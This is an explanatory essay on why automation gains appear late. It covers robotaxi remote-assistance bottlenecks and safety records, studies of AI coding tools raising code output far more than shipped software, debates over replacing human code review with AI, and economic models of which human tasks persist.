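Many people expected a service to follow soon. In 2012 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years. General Motors planned to open a robotaxi service through its subsidiary Cruise in 2019 but postponed it that summer. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In March 2026 a California official said Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's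 Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2005 | Five vehicles finish DARPA's desert race |
| 2010 | Google's cars drive demonstration routes on public roads |
| December 2018 | Waymo starts charging for rides near Phoenix, with a safety driver who can take over |
| October 2020 | Waymo offers the public rides near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel |
| June 2022 | California lets Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco |
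| August 2023 | California gives Waymo the same permission |
| November 2024 | Waymo opens to everyone in Los Angeles |
| September 2026 | Waymo serves 13 metropolitan areas |

The wait from demonstration to driverless service was ten years near Phoenix and thirteen for Waymo in San Francisco. The final permits took little of that time. CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*, a log kept by California's transport regulator, shows that in November 2021 Cruise applied to charge for rides and received a decision seven months later. Waymo applied in December 2022 and waited eight months. Both companies had needed other permits first, but they were testing on public roads throughout.

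### Why the last person in the car matters

A taxi company has to pay a safety driver for the whole shift, just as it would pay an ordinary driver. If better software means the safety driver takes over once every 10,000 miles instead of once every ten, the ride becomes safer, but the wage bill stays the same, and the company also has to buy sensors and computers. In Amdahl's formula, p stays at zero until the company no longer needs a person in the car, and then it jumps.

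Infante illustrates the jump with a firm that translates books. A human translator earns $60 an hour and takes 300 hours to translate a book of 5,000 sentences, so each book costs $18,000. Checking even a flawless machine translation takes 100 hours and costs $6,000, so a better machine can't bring the cost below that while the firm checks everything. If the firm stops checking, it pays almost nothing for labour but loses an assumed $50 in future business for every wrong sentence. With a machine that gets 90 per cent of sentences right, it would lose $25,000 a book, more than the human translator costs. On these figures, the firm should stop checking once the machine gets about 97.5 per cent of sentences right.

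A driving mistake can kill someone, so self-driving software has to be far more reliable than translation software before a company can stop checking it. Partial automation saves a translation firm labour because checking a page is quicker than translating it. Watching the road takes as long as driving, so a robotaxi company saves little labour until it can remove the safety driver.

Once that person works remotely, they can help many cars, because each car needs help only occasionally. A reader of Infante's essay pointed out that Cruise's remote workers each looked after 15 to 20 cars in 2023. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Some of those cars are always parked or charging, so each worker covers fewer than 43 cars on the road. But even one person for every 15 cars is 93 per cent less labour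 than a safety driver in each.

### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how a car gets help from a remote agent when it meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an odd arrangement. The car sends a question, for example which lane the cones close. The agent looks at live video from the car's cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. The agent then answers the question, tells the car which lane to use or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path around the obstacle. The car checks the suggestion against its sensor data and may reject it. The car stays in control throughout, and the agent returns to a pool to wait for the next car.

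Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about this work in February 2026. Waymo replied that its agents answer within seconds on average, and that the car usually resolves the question itself before the agent responds. Some requests don't involve driving, such as checking whether the car is clean. About half the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A more senior team, all in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing.

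Waymo's agents cannot drive the cars, though they have a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo had never used this tool outside training. Tesla's remote staff can drive at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in, but California's regulator publishes some of this data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped a Waymo car in the state between July and September 2026. That is about four for every hundred rides, or one every 200 miles. If the national fleet had stopped as often in February, when it drove 4 million miles a week, each of the 70 agents would have handled fewer than two stops an hour. Their workload is probably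 higher, since cars also send questions to staff without stopping.

Waymo told Markey that requests grow more slowly than mileage because the software keeps improving. Hubbard found no sign of this in the latest data, where the rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Two quarters are too few to refute Waymo's long-run claim.

Remote staff also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that an agent gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car was supposed to reject unsafe advice but didn't. Agents' mistakes can't explain every such case, because Waymo had already recalled its software in December 2025 over cars passing school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that federal regulators opened an inquiry into the recall's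 fix in November 2026, after finding that most of the reported incidents had happened since Waymo installed it.

### The rest of the driver's job

Remote agents are a small part of the workforce. Before Waymo opens in a city, people drive its cars by hand to map the streets and test the software. Mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security guards work at the depots where the cars charge. When a car can't continue, a support worker calls the passenger through the car's speakers and sends a roadside crew if necessary. A passenger who leaves a door open can strand the car, and in Atlanta Waymo has paid DoorDash delivery workers to close doors.

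Waymo's letter mentions hundreds of such jobs in the cities it serves but gives no total, so it is hard to say how much labour a ride takes in all. Conventional taxi fleets need mechanics and cleaners too, but someone who drives for Uber usually cleans, fuels and parks the car without extra pay. Waymo has to organise and pay for each of those tasks separately.

Some of the work has moved to police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers, whom Waymo doesn't pay. The company has trained more than 25,000 of them to deal with its cars. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six occasions on which they had to move one. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a case in Austin where a Waymo was blocking an ambulance on its way to a shooting and a police officer moved the car,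 which a driver would have done without help.

### The San Francisco power cut

Sharing remote staff works as long as the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in streets that were already jammed, and Waymo suspended the service.

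SFCTA, the county's transport authority, gives the city's side, counting more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. That figure may count some cars more than once, since the whole national fleet was only about twice as large. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

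Waymo is the main source for the claim that a surge in requests caused the delays. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company repeated this explanation to the state regulator in January, but would not say how many cars had stalled or when. It later released some data on the stoppages. The explanation is still plausible, because at the normal rate estimated above, Waymo's nationwide fleet would take about 13 hours to produce 1,500 stops. City officials also had trouble reaching the company, and once waited almost an hour for a response. But gridlock would have trapped some cars however quickly the agents answered.

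The confirmation requests were a hidden bottleneck that Waymo itself had created. It added them as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo has since begun giving the cars information about outages so that they hesitate less at dark junctions. A software update can therefore relieve this bottleneck, but retrieving a stranded car still takes a person and a vehicle.

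A car's behaviour while it waits for remote help matters as much as the length of the wait. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora requires its driverless trucks to remain safe if no remote worker answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Engineers call a system level 4 if it needs no human to fall back on. An analysis from Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, suggests that a vehicle may not deserve that label if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

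### Crashes, cones and hand signals

Cruise collapsed over what one of its cars did after a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over is normally the right thing to do after a collision, but a human driver would probably have realised that someone was under the car. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented information about the safety of its cars. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

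Waymo's most recent trouble has been on freeways, which it had opened to passengers in five markets. It halted freeway rides for more than two months in 2026 and resumed them at the end of July. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). This kind of recall is a change to the software.

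The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). On another freeway, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's motor vehicle department barred the company from freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. It said that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 closure and that its cars hit nothing there (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

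Later that month Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), though another report put the number at 3,871. One was for cars that enter closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other was for cars that don't stay stopped when a police officer signals them to, which Waymo had reportedly already fixed. Waymo (2024) had listed responding to hand signals among the features it developed with advice from emergency officials. A car can have a feature like that for years and still fail in situations too rare to come up in testing.

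### How well the service works

Waymo kept growing through most of these problems. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week across the country. By September it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone, 50 per cent more than a year earlier and a record for the state, according to Hubbard. In November it was operating in 15 cities. Its main safety result is that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

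Waymo divides its cars' crashes by the miles they have driven, then compares this rate with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas. The table shows the rates published on Waymo's website as of March 2026. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Crashes with a reported injury, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All locations | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% |
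| San Francisco | 0.77 | 7.47 | 90% |
| Austin | 0.65 | 3.34 | 81% |
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 1.98 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 2.50 | 64% |

The reduction is large in every city, but its size depends a lot on the human benchmark, which is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The headline figure could therefore change if Waymo shifted more of its driving to other cities, even if its cars drove no differently. Human drivers also fail to report some minor crashes, so serious injury rates are easier to compare. Waymo had 0.02 serious injuries per million miles, against 0.22 for human drivers.

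None of the checks on these numbers is fully independent of Waymo. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than among human drivers. Waymo also reports every contact, however minor, to California's regulator. Hubbard calculates that it had 201 collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove more. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) found that crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet grew but had fallen per mile, and that most were minor. These collision figures show that the cars are becoming safer, but not how much safer they are than people, because human drivers don't report every scrape.

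Waymo now finds it much easier to add miles than passengers. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles*, found that only 54 per cent of its California miles had a passenger on board. By the third quarter of 2026 that share had fallen to 52 per cent. In that quarter Waymo's cars drove 18 per cent more miles in California than in the one before, but gave 3 per cent fewer rides. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, sent cars to prepare new areas or spread them badly after the first freeway pause, but the data don't show which. Empty miles use staff time as well as electricity, because cars stop for remote help about as often per mile however many people they carry.

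## Why has far more code produced only a little more software?

Waymo drove more miles in the summer of 2026 without carrying more passengers. Similarly, much of the extra code that developers now write with AI has not become software that people use. Writing code is a programmer's best-known task, but it is only the first step towards a working product.

Developers write lines of code in files and save each small set of related changes as a commit, with a short description. They then open a pull request, which contains one or more commits, to ask colleagues to add the changes to the shared version of the program. During code review, a colleague reads the changes, comments on them and may ask for corrections before approving them. Someone then merges the pull request, which makes the changes part of the project. From time to time, the team packages the project as a release that users can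 install.

### Commits up 180 per cent, releases up 30

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures what happens at each step when developers start using AI. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and combines GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on who used which tool. The tools belong to three generations. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as the developer types. A supervised agent edits files and runs tests while the developer watches. An autonomous agent works on a whole task alone and returns a pull request.

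They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one who never did, and used the second developer's record from exactly a year earlier. By 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI in private, so a same-year comparison would have hidden part of the effect. They also required the second developer to have opened a pull request on the matching date, because people tend to try new tools when they are busy, and a less busy match would have exaggerated the gain. The table shows how much more adopters' output had risen than their matches' 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, with each developer measured against their own earlier average.

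| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

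The last column is the sum of the separate effects, although the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. Autonomous agents have no figure for releases because they can't release software themselves.

The top row exaggerates the gain, since AI tools tend to write longer code than people do. Commits are a better measure, but 180 per cent still overstates the growth in total output. That figure averages each developer's percentage change, and the least active quarter of developers gained far more from supervised agents (217 per cent) than the most active quarter (62 per cent), who write most of the code. Some of the rise may also reflect developers adopting the tools during busy spells. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software, and found that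 commits rose 23 per cent after developers adopted it.

The figure for releases is less certain than the one for commits. It covers far fewer developers, because most had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. Releases rose 29 per cent among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but showed no clear rise among users of the two other agents. A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains. If a team that publishes a new version every month starts putting twice as many features in each, the count stays the same.

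### How the gain shrinks at each step

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every step combines the material from the step before with fresh human effort. Suppose AI multiplies the incoming material by A while the effort at this step stays the same. The step's output then grows by the factor

G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is the CES function again, written as a ratio of new output to old. θ is the percentage by which the step's output rises when incoming material rises by 1 per cent from its pre-AI level. σ is the elasticity of substitution between that material and the human effort. Each step's G becomes the A for the next, so a gain can be followed along the chain.

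They estimated θ and σ from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so every later gain must have come through the chain. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Raising 3.28 to the power −3 gives 0.028, three quarters of that is 0.021, and adding 0.25 gives 0.271. Raising this to the power −1/3 gives 1.54, so the model predicts a 54 per cent rise in files. The observed rise was 51 per cent.

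The next table carries the calculation through to releases. Its last column sets A to infinity, as if code cost no time at all.

| | Observed with autocomplete | Model | Model with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | +50.8% | +54.5% | +58.7% |
| Commits | +35.9% | +30.2% | +31.7% |
| Pull requests | +11.0% | +19.2% | +20.0% |
| Projects worked on | +13.6% | +13.0% | +13.5% |
| Releases | +10.2% | +9.1% | +9.5% |

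If the model is right, the autocomplete of 2022 had already produced nearly all the gain in releases that faster code-writing could bring. Writing code instantly would have added less than half a percentage point. But releases rose by 20 per cent with supervised agents, about twice the limit for faster code-writing alone, so those agents must also help with later steps. That is plausible, because they can summarise changes, write documentation and point reviewers to the relevant context.

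In the model, a tool that enters nearer the end of the chain raises releases more because its gain shrinks at fewer steps. Doubling lines of code raises releases by 8 per cent, since the gain shrinks at five steps, while doubling pull requests raises them by 25 per cent, since the gain shrinks at only two. A tool that raised pull requests by just 20 per cent would raise releases as much as unlimited code would.

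These figures depend on a rough model. It fits two numbers to five observations, assumes that θ and σ are the same at every step, and counts "projects worked on" as a stage of production, which is questionable. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. The most important assumption is that human effort at the later steps stays fixed. Developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, and then more of the extra code ends up in finished software. Similarly, the economy of houses and code grew more when coders could retrain as builders.

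The bottleneck has also moved as each generation of tools has taken on later steps in software development. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if tools keep taking on later steps.

### New apps with few users

More software has reached the public. Developers added 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google's app store rose from 42,000 a month to about 60,000 after a long decline.

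Total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024 on Apple's and Google's stores, and they kept falling for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people don't find them. The distinction matters for what AI could change, because a better model might test and polish an app but can't give people more time to use it. The app stores also leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where having few users may not mean the software has failed.

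### Finished work inside companies

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied that kind of software with data from Jellyfish, whose product shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. They could follow work from the first line of code until a team marked the task as finished. The August version of the paper covers 718 firms and about 300 million recorded events from January 2021 to March 2026.

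Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took longer at some firms than at others. Chen and Stratton assume that these delays had little to do with how fast a firm was growing. This lets them compare changes at firms that had just adopted a tool with changes over the same months at firms that had not.

Coding agents raised lines of code by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, mainly because they average over everyone at a firm, including people who hardly used the tools. Chen and Stratton then looked at finished tasks in Jira, a program teams use to record their work. A task counts as finished once its code is running in the live product. The number of finished tasks rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the data rule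 out an increase of more than 12 per cent. So at most about half of the gain in pull requests reached finished work. Chen and Stratton also found only a small and uncertain rise in the number of finished projects and features.

Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and the average predicted time did not change after firms adopted AI. This answers the objection that a release might simply contain more than before. They also found no clear effect on jobs. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in a firm's total employment, but not a fall of up to 13.8 per cent in engineering jobs.

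They attribute the shortfall with agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In their model, AI affects both the number and quality of drafts, so it can add to reviewers' work by producing more drafts or worse ones.

The estimates above are from the August version. A revised version dated 14 November covers fewer firms (655) but adds five months of data. It includes 720,542 engineers and 445 million events up to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Woodruff, a software developer, had argued days earlier that AI produces code faster than people can read it, and he thinks the revision supports this.

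Other research is mixed on whether AI drafts are worse. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review than human-written code. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which compares five coding agents, finds that on several measures quality differs more among the agents than between agents and humans. A firm may therefore be able to reduce the problem by choosing a better agent.

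Much depends on where people spend their time. Suppose a team works 100 hours a week, and each change takes four hours to write and one to review, so the team finishes 20 changes a week. AI cuts the writing to one hour, but the drafts are worse, so each review takes an hour and a half.

- If the team still spends only 20 hours a week on review, it finishes 13 changes, fewer than before.
- If people move to wherever the work is, it finishes 40, and review takes up 60 hours instead of 20.
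- If AI then makes writing instant, it finishes 67. Cutting review to half an hour, with writing still at one hour, would have the same effect.
- If AI does both, it finishes 200.

Firms in Chen and Stratton's data seem to fall between the first two cases. Moving people to other work is slow, and many programmers would rather write code than read it. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer still advises companies to make teams smaller and move the people this frees up to merging, releasing and maintaining software.

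### The company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm asked its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged, and the firm paid for unlimited use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

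AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues found a gain of about 1.5 times when they compared developers with their own earlier output and with co-workers in the same month. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026. It could have come from better models and AI reviewers, or from something unrelated to AI, so they put the true effect between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 per cent, and the 18 per cent gain could have been due to chance. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

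The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and new features roughly doubled, so the developers don't appear to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes grew faster, by 2.6 times, but the data can't show whether they repaired old faults or faults in the new code.

The gain was 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. This difference may help explain why experienced developers working on mature open-source projects were 19 per cent slower with AI in a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The developers used tools from early 2025, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

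Surprisingly, review did not stop the company's pull requests from rising to 3.1 times their earlier number. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The company coped mostly by relying less on human review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
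| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, these shares imply that roughly nine times as many as before had no human review. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, the same as before the target, but approved about twice as many without comment. So the reviewers' capacity for careful reading hardly changed, and the company let more code through without it.

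This doesn't seem to have caused an obvious drop in quality. Reverts, in which developers undo a merged change, did not grow as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But reverts miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, faults that someone repairs in a later change, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues say their evidence counts against a sudden fall in quality but can't rule out a slow one.

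People are also reviewing open-source code for AI research less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that regular contributors typically submitted 183 per cent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. People still formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. But they wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, and they reviewed less than 30 per cent of the pull requests from contributors who ran fleets of agents.

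The result from He and colleagues doesn't contradict Chen and Stratton's, because the two studies measure different things. A merged pull request is an intermediate product. It may add a feature that customers want or correct last week's mistake, and He and colleagues had no record of tasks with which to distinguish the two. If the parameters from GitHub applied to this company, a 2.09-fold rise in pull requests would increase releases by about 26 per cent. The company also had unlimited tool budgets, many new projects and managers pushing for adoption, so most firms should expect a smaller gain.

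### Can AI take over the reviewing?

If reading code is the bottleneck, the obvious remedy is to have AI do it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied how well this was working at a large software company in the summer of 2026. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom reviewed unusually large amounts of code, and surveyed 2,590 others. Of the survey respondents, 82 per cent had used AI to review code, 78 per cent said it had made their reviews better, and 68 per cent said it had made them faster.

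Yet 56 per cent said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, against 22 per cent who said it had become easier. Those who used AI to review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, probably because people turn to AI when they are overloaded. The survey shows that widespread use of AI reviewers had not removed the bottleneck at this company, but it can't show how much worse the bottleneck would have been without them, and only 9 per cent of the people invited responded.

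The answers suggest several reasons. Just over half of respondents said AI comments missed important problems at least half the time, so a person still had to read the code. Pull requests had become larger. Respondents also reported more cases in which the author couldn't explain a change because an agent had written it and the author hadn't looked closely. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but introduced a fault in how people normally view their mail, which the team noticed only after merging the fix.

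Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* that most changes no longer need a human reviewer. If a team added AI reviewers but still required human ones, he would expect that to fail. He says agents can now do everything that review is for, including finding faults, enforcing a team's style and explaining the code to newcomers. They can also read the whole program and run its tests, while a human reviewer usually sees only the changed lines. He also argues that human review of AI code gives false comfort, because the code looks right, the tests pass and a tired reviewer approves it. Review takes 10 to 15 per cent of developers' working time and often delays a change by more than a day, he adds, while the number of faults that only a human would catch keeps shrinking.

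He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code that a named person must legally take responsibility for. Some companies have already gone further. The software firm StrongDM tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", as quoted by Newman and colleagues. By contrast, the Debian project, which maintains a widely used free operating system, requires human review of every pull request.

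Of Monperrus's arguments, the evidence best supports the claim that code review gives false comfort. At the company studied by He and colleagues, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything, and it is hard to know how carefully they read them. An older study at Microsoft, which Monperrus cites, concluded that code reviews seldom caught deep logic errors even before AI. If so, a company that drops routine review loses less protection than it might think.

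Monperrus's claim that agents can replace the rest is harder to accept. Much of his evidence concerns how well agents fix known problems or how useful their comments look. Finding a fault that nobody has reported is a different task, and the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey said AI often fails at it. An agent may also miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code, especially if both run on the same model. Langlotz made a similar point about radiology, that a weaker human reader still helps by making different mistakes from the software. Monperrus lists shared failures as a topic for research, so he doesn't treat the question as settled.

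The best evidence on his side is that revert rates stayed flat, but at the company that reported this, a person still looked at two thirds of the pull requests. Nobody in these studies randomly assigned some changes to human review and others to AI alone. Such an experiment would be much easier to run on software than on patients, and it could follow each change long enough to catch faults that don't show up in revert rates.

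When Newman and colleagues asked developers which remedies had helped most, apart from AI reviewers, the most popular answer was expecting authors to review their own changes, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague to read them. This shifts some of the work to authors without removing it, but an author who has to explain the code may catch mistakes that would take a colleague much longer to find.

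Ending human review would also save less time than calling it a bottleneck suggests. The median developer in the survey spent six to ten hours a week on it, so in a 40-hour week, dropping it entirely would let that person do at most a third more other work. The greater benefit would probably be shorter waits, because a code change may sit in a queue for a day before a review that takes only minutes.

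## Why do these constraints show up late, and which of them last?

Programmers reviewed each other's code long before AI, but review did not look like a limit because people write code slowly and colleagues could usually keep up. Six things, often several at once, hid the bottlenecks in radiology, driving and software.

- A step looks cheap while the step before it is slow. Volunteers could patch open-source software in their spare time until AI began finding flaws by the thousand.
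- The person who does the headline task also does things that nobody pays for separately. A taxi driver closes the door that a passenger left open.
- Tests contain common cases, and practice brings rare ones. Waymo's cars were driving millions of miles a week before several of them entered closed construction lanes.
- Machine output needs checks that human output did not. A radiologist who reads a scan alone has no software marks to examine and dismiss.
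- Rules on liability start to matter only when the last person is about to leave. An insurer has little reason to object to software while a doctor signs every report.
- Cheaper output raises demand. American doctors ordered far more scans after hospitals switched from film to digital images, though faster reading was probably only one reason.

A careful time study before automation could have caught the driver's unpaid services, because someone was already performing them. The other five constraints either did not exist yet or took so little time that leaving them out seemed harmless. The constraints also appear at different times, since a queue for patches forms within weeks, while growth in demand can take a decade.

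### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described several of these problems in industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the designers may have given little thought to supporting operators in doing them.

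One of those duties is watching the machine. Experiments since the 1950s had shown that even a motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Checking the machine's decisions is no easier. The computer processes more information, and faster, than the operator can, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, Bainbridge wrote, it has given the human monitor "an impossible task".

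She also noticed why the problem might show up late. Operators lose skills they don't use, and they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors never would, so the shortage of skill might appear only a generation later. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models a similar problem in careers. In the model, when machines take over junior tasks and save only a little money, fewer people enter careers that reward experience, and long-run output falls. This is only a theoretical possibility, and radiology shows no sign of it so far, since American hospitals offer record numbers of training posts.

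Robotaxi companies have avoided part of Bainbridge's problem. The car calls a remote agent when it is unsure, so nobody has to watch the road continuously. But a car that fails to recognise a closed lane won't call for help, which is the same problem Bainbridge raised about the broken alarm. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. This applies to robotaxis too, since Waymo's remote agents had used their tool for moving a stopped car only in training.

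### What people do with the time a machine frees

Bainbridge expected the work left to people after automation to get harder, but some economists expect people to do it better because they have more time for it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) starts from a theory named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, a job's output is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the whole product.

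Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the model. A worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a. If a machine takes over k tasks and does each at quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the rest:

output = θ^k · (a·h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose the job has five tasks and the worker does each at quality 1. A machine then takes over one of them and does it equally well. The worker now has a quarter more time for each of the other four, and output rises from 1 to 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. Output would be at least as high as before even if the machine were only 41 per cent as good as the worker.

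The same formula gives the quality the machine needs at each further task if output is to rise.

| Tasks the machine already does | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality it needs at the next one | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1.25 | 5 |

The last task is so much harder to take over because the worker now spends all day on it and does it better, so a machine that only matched the worker's old standard would be a large step down. This is one reason a final human task might last, but the table leaves out wages. A firm that automates the last task stops paying the worker, so Imas expects firms to invest most heavily in automation when only one task is left. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may adopt automation in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly.

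The model's weakest assumption is that quality rises in proportion to time. A radiologist who spends twice as long on a scan does not see twice as much. But there is field evidence for a milder version. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports an experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally both scan goods and take payment. Those who scanned faster took longer over payment, and when a machine took over one task, cashiers put more effort into the other.

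In *Workflows and Automation*, Philip Trammell reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about early gains, because people often learn one task by doing another. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes his argument about programmers. If someone spends five hours writing code and five debugging it, having AI write the code saves no time if debugging unfamiliar code takes twice as long. Automating the first few tasks in a workflow therefore adds little, and automating the rest adds more, because nobody then needs the knowledge gained by doing the work.

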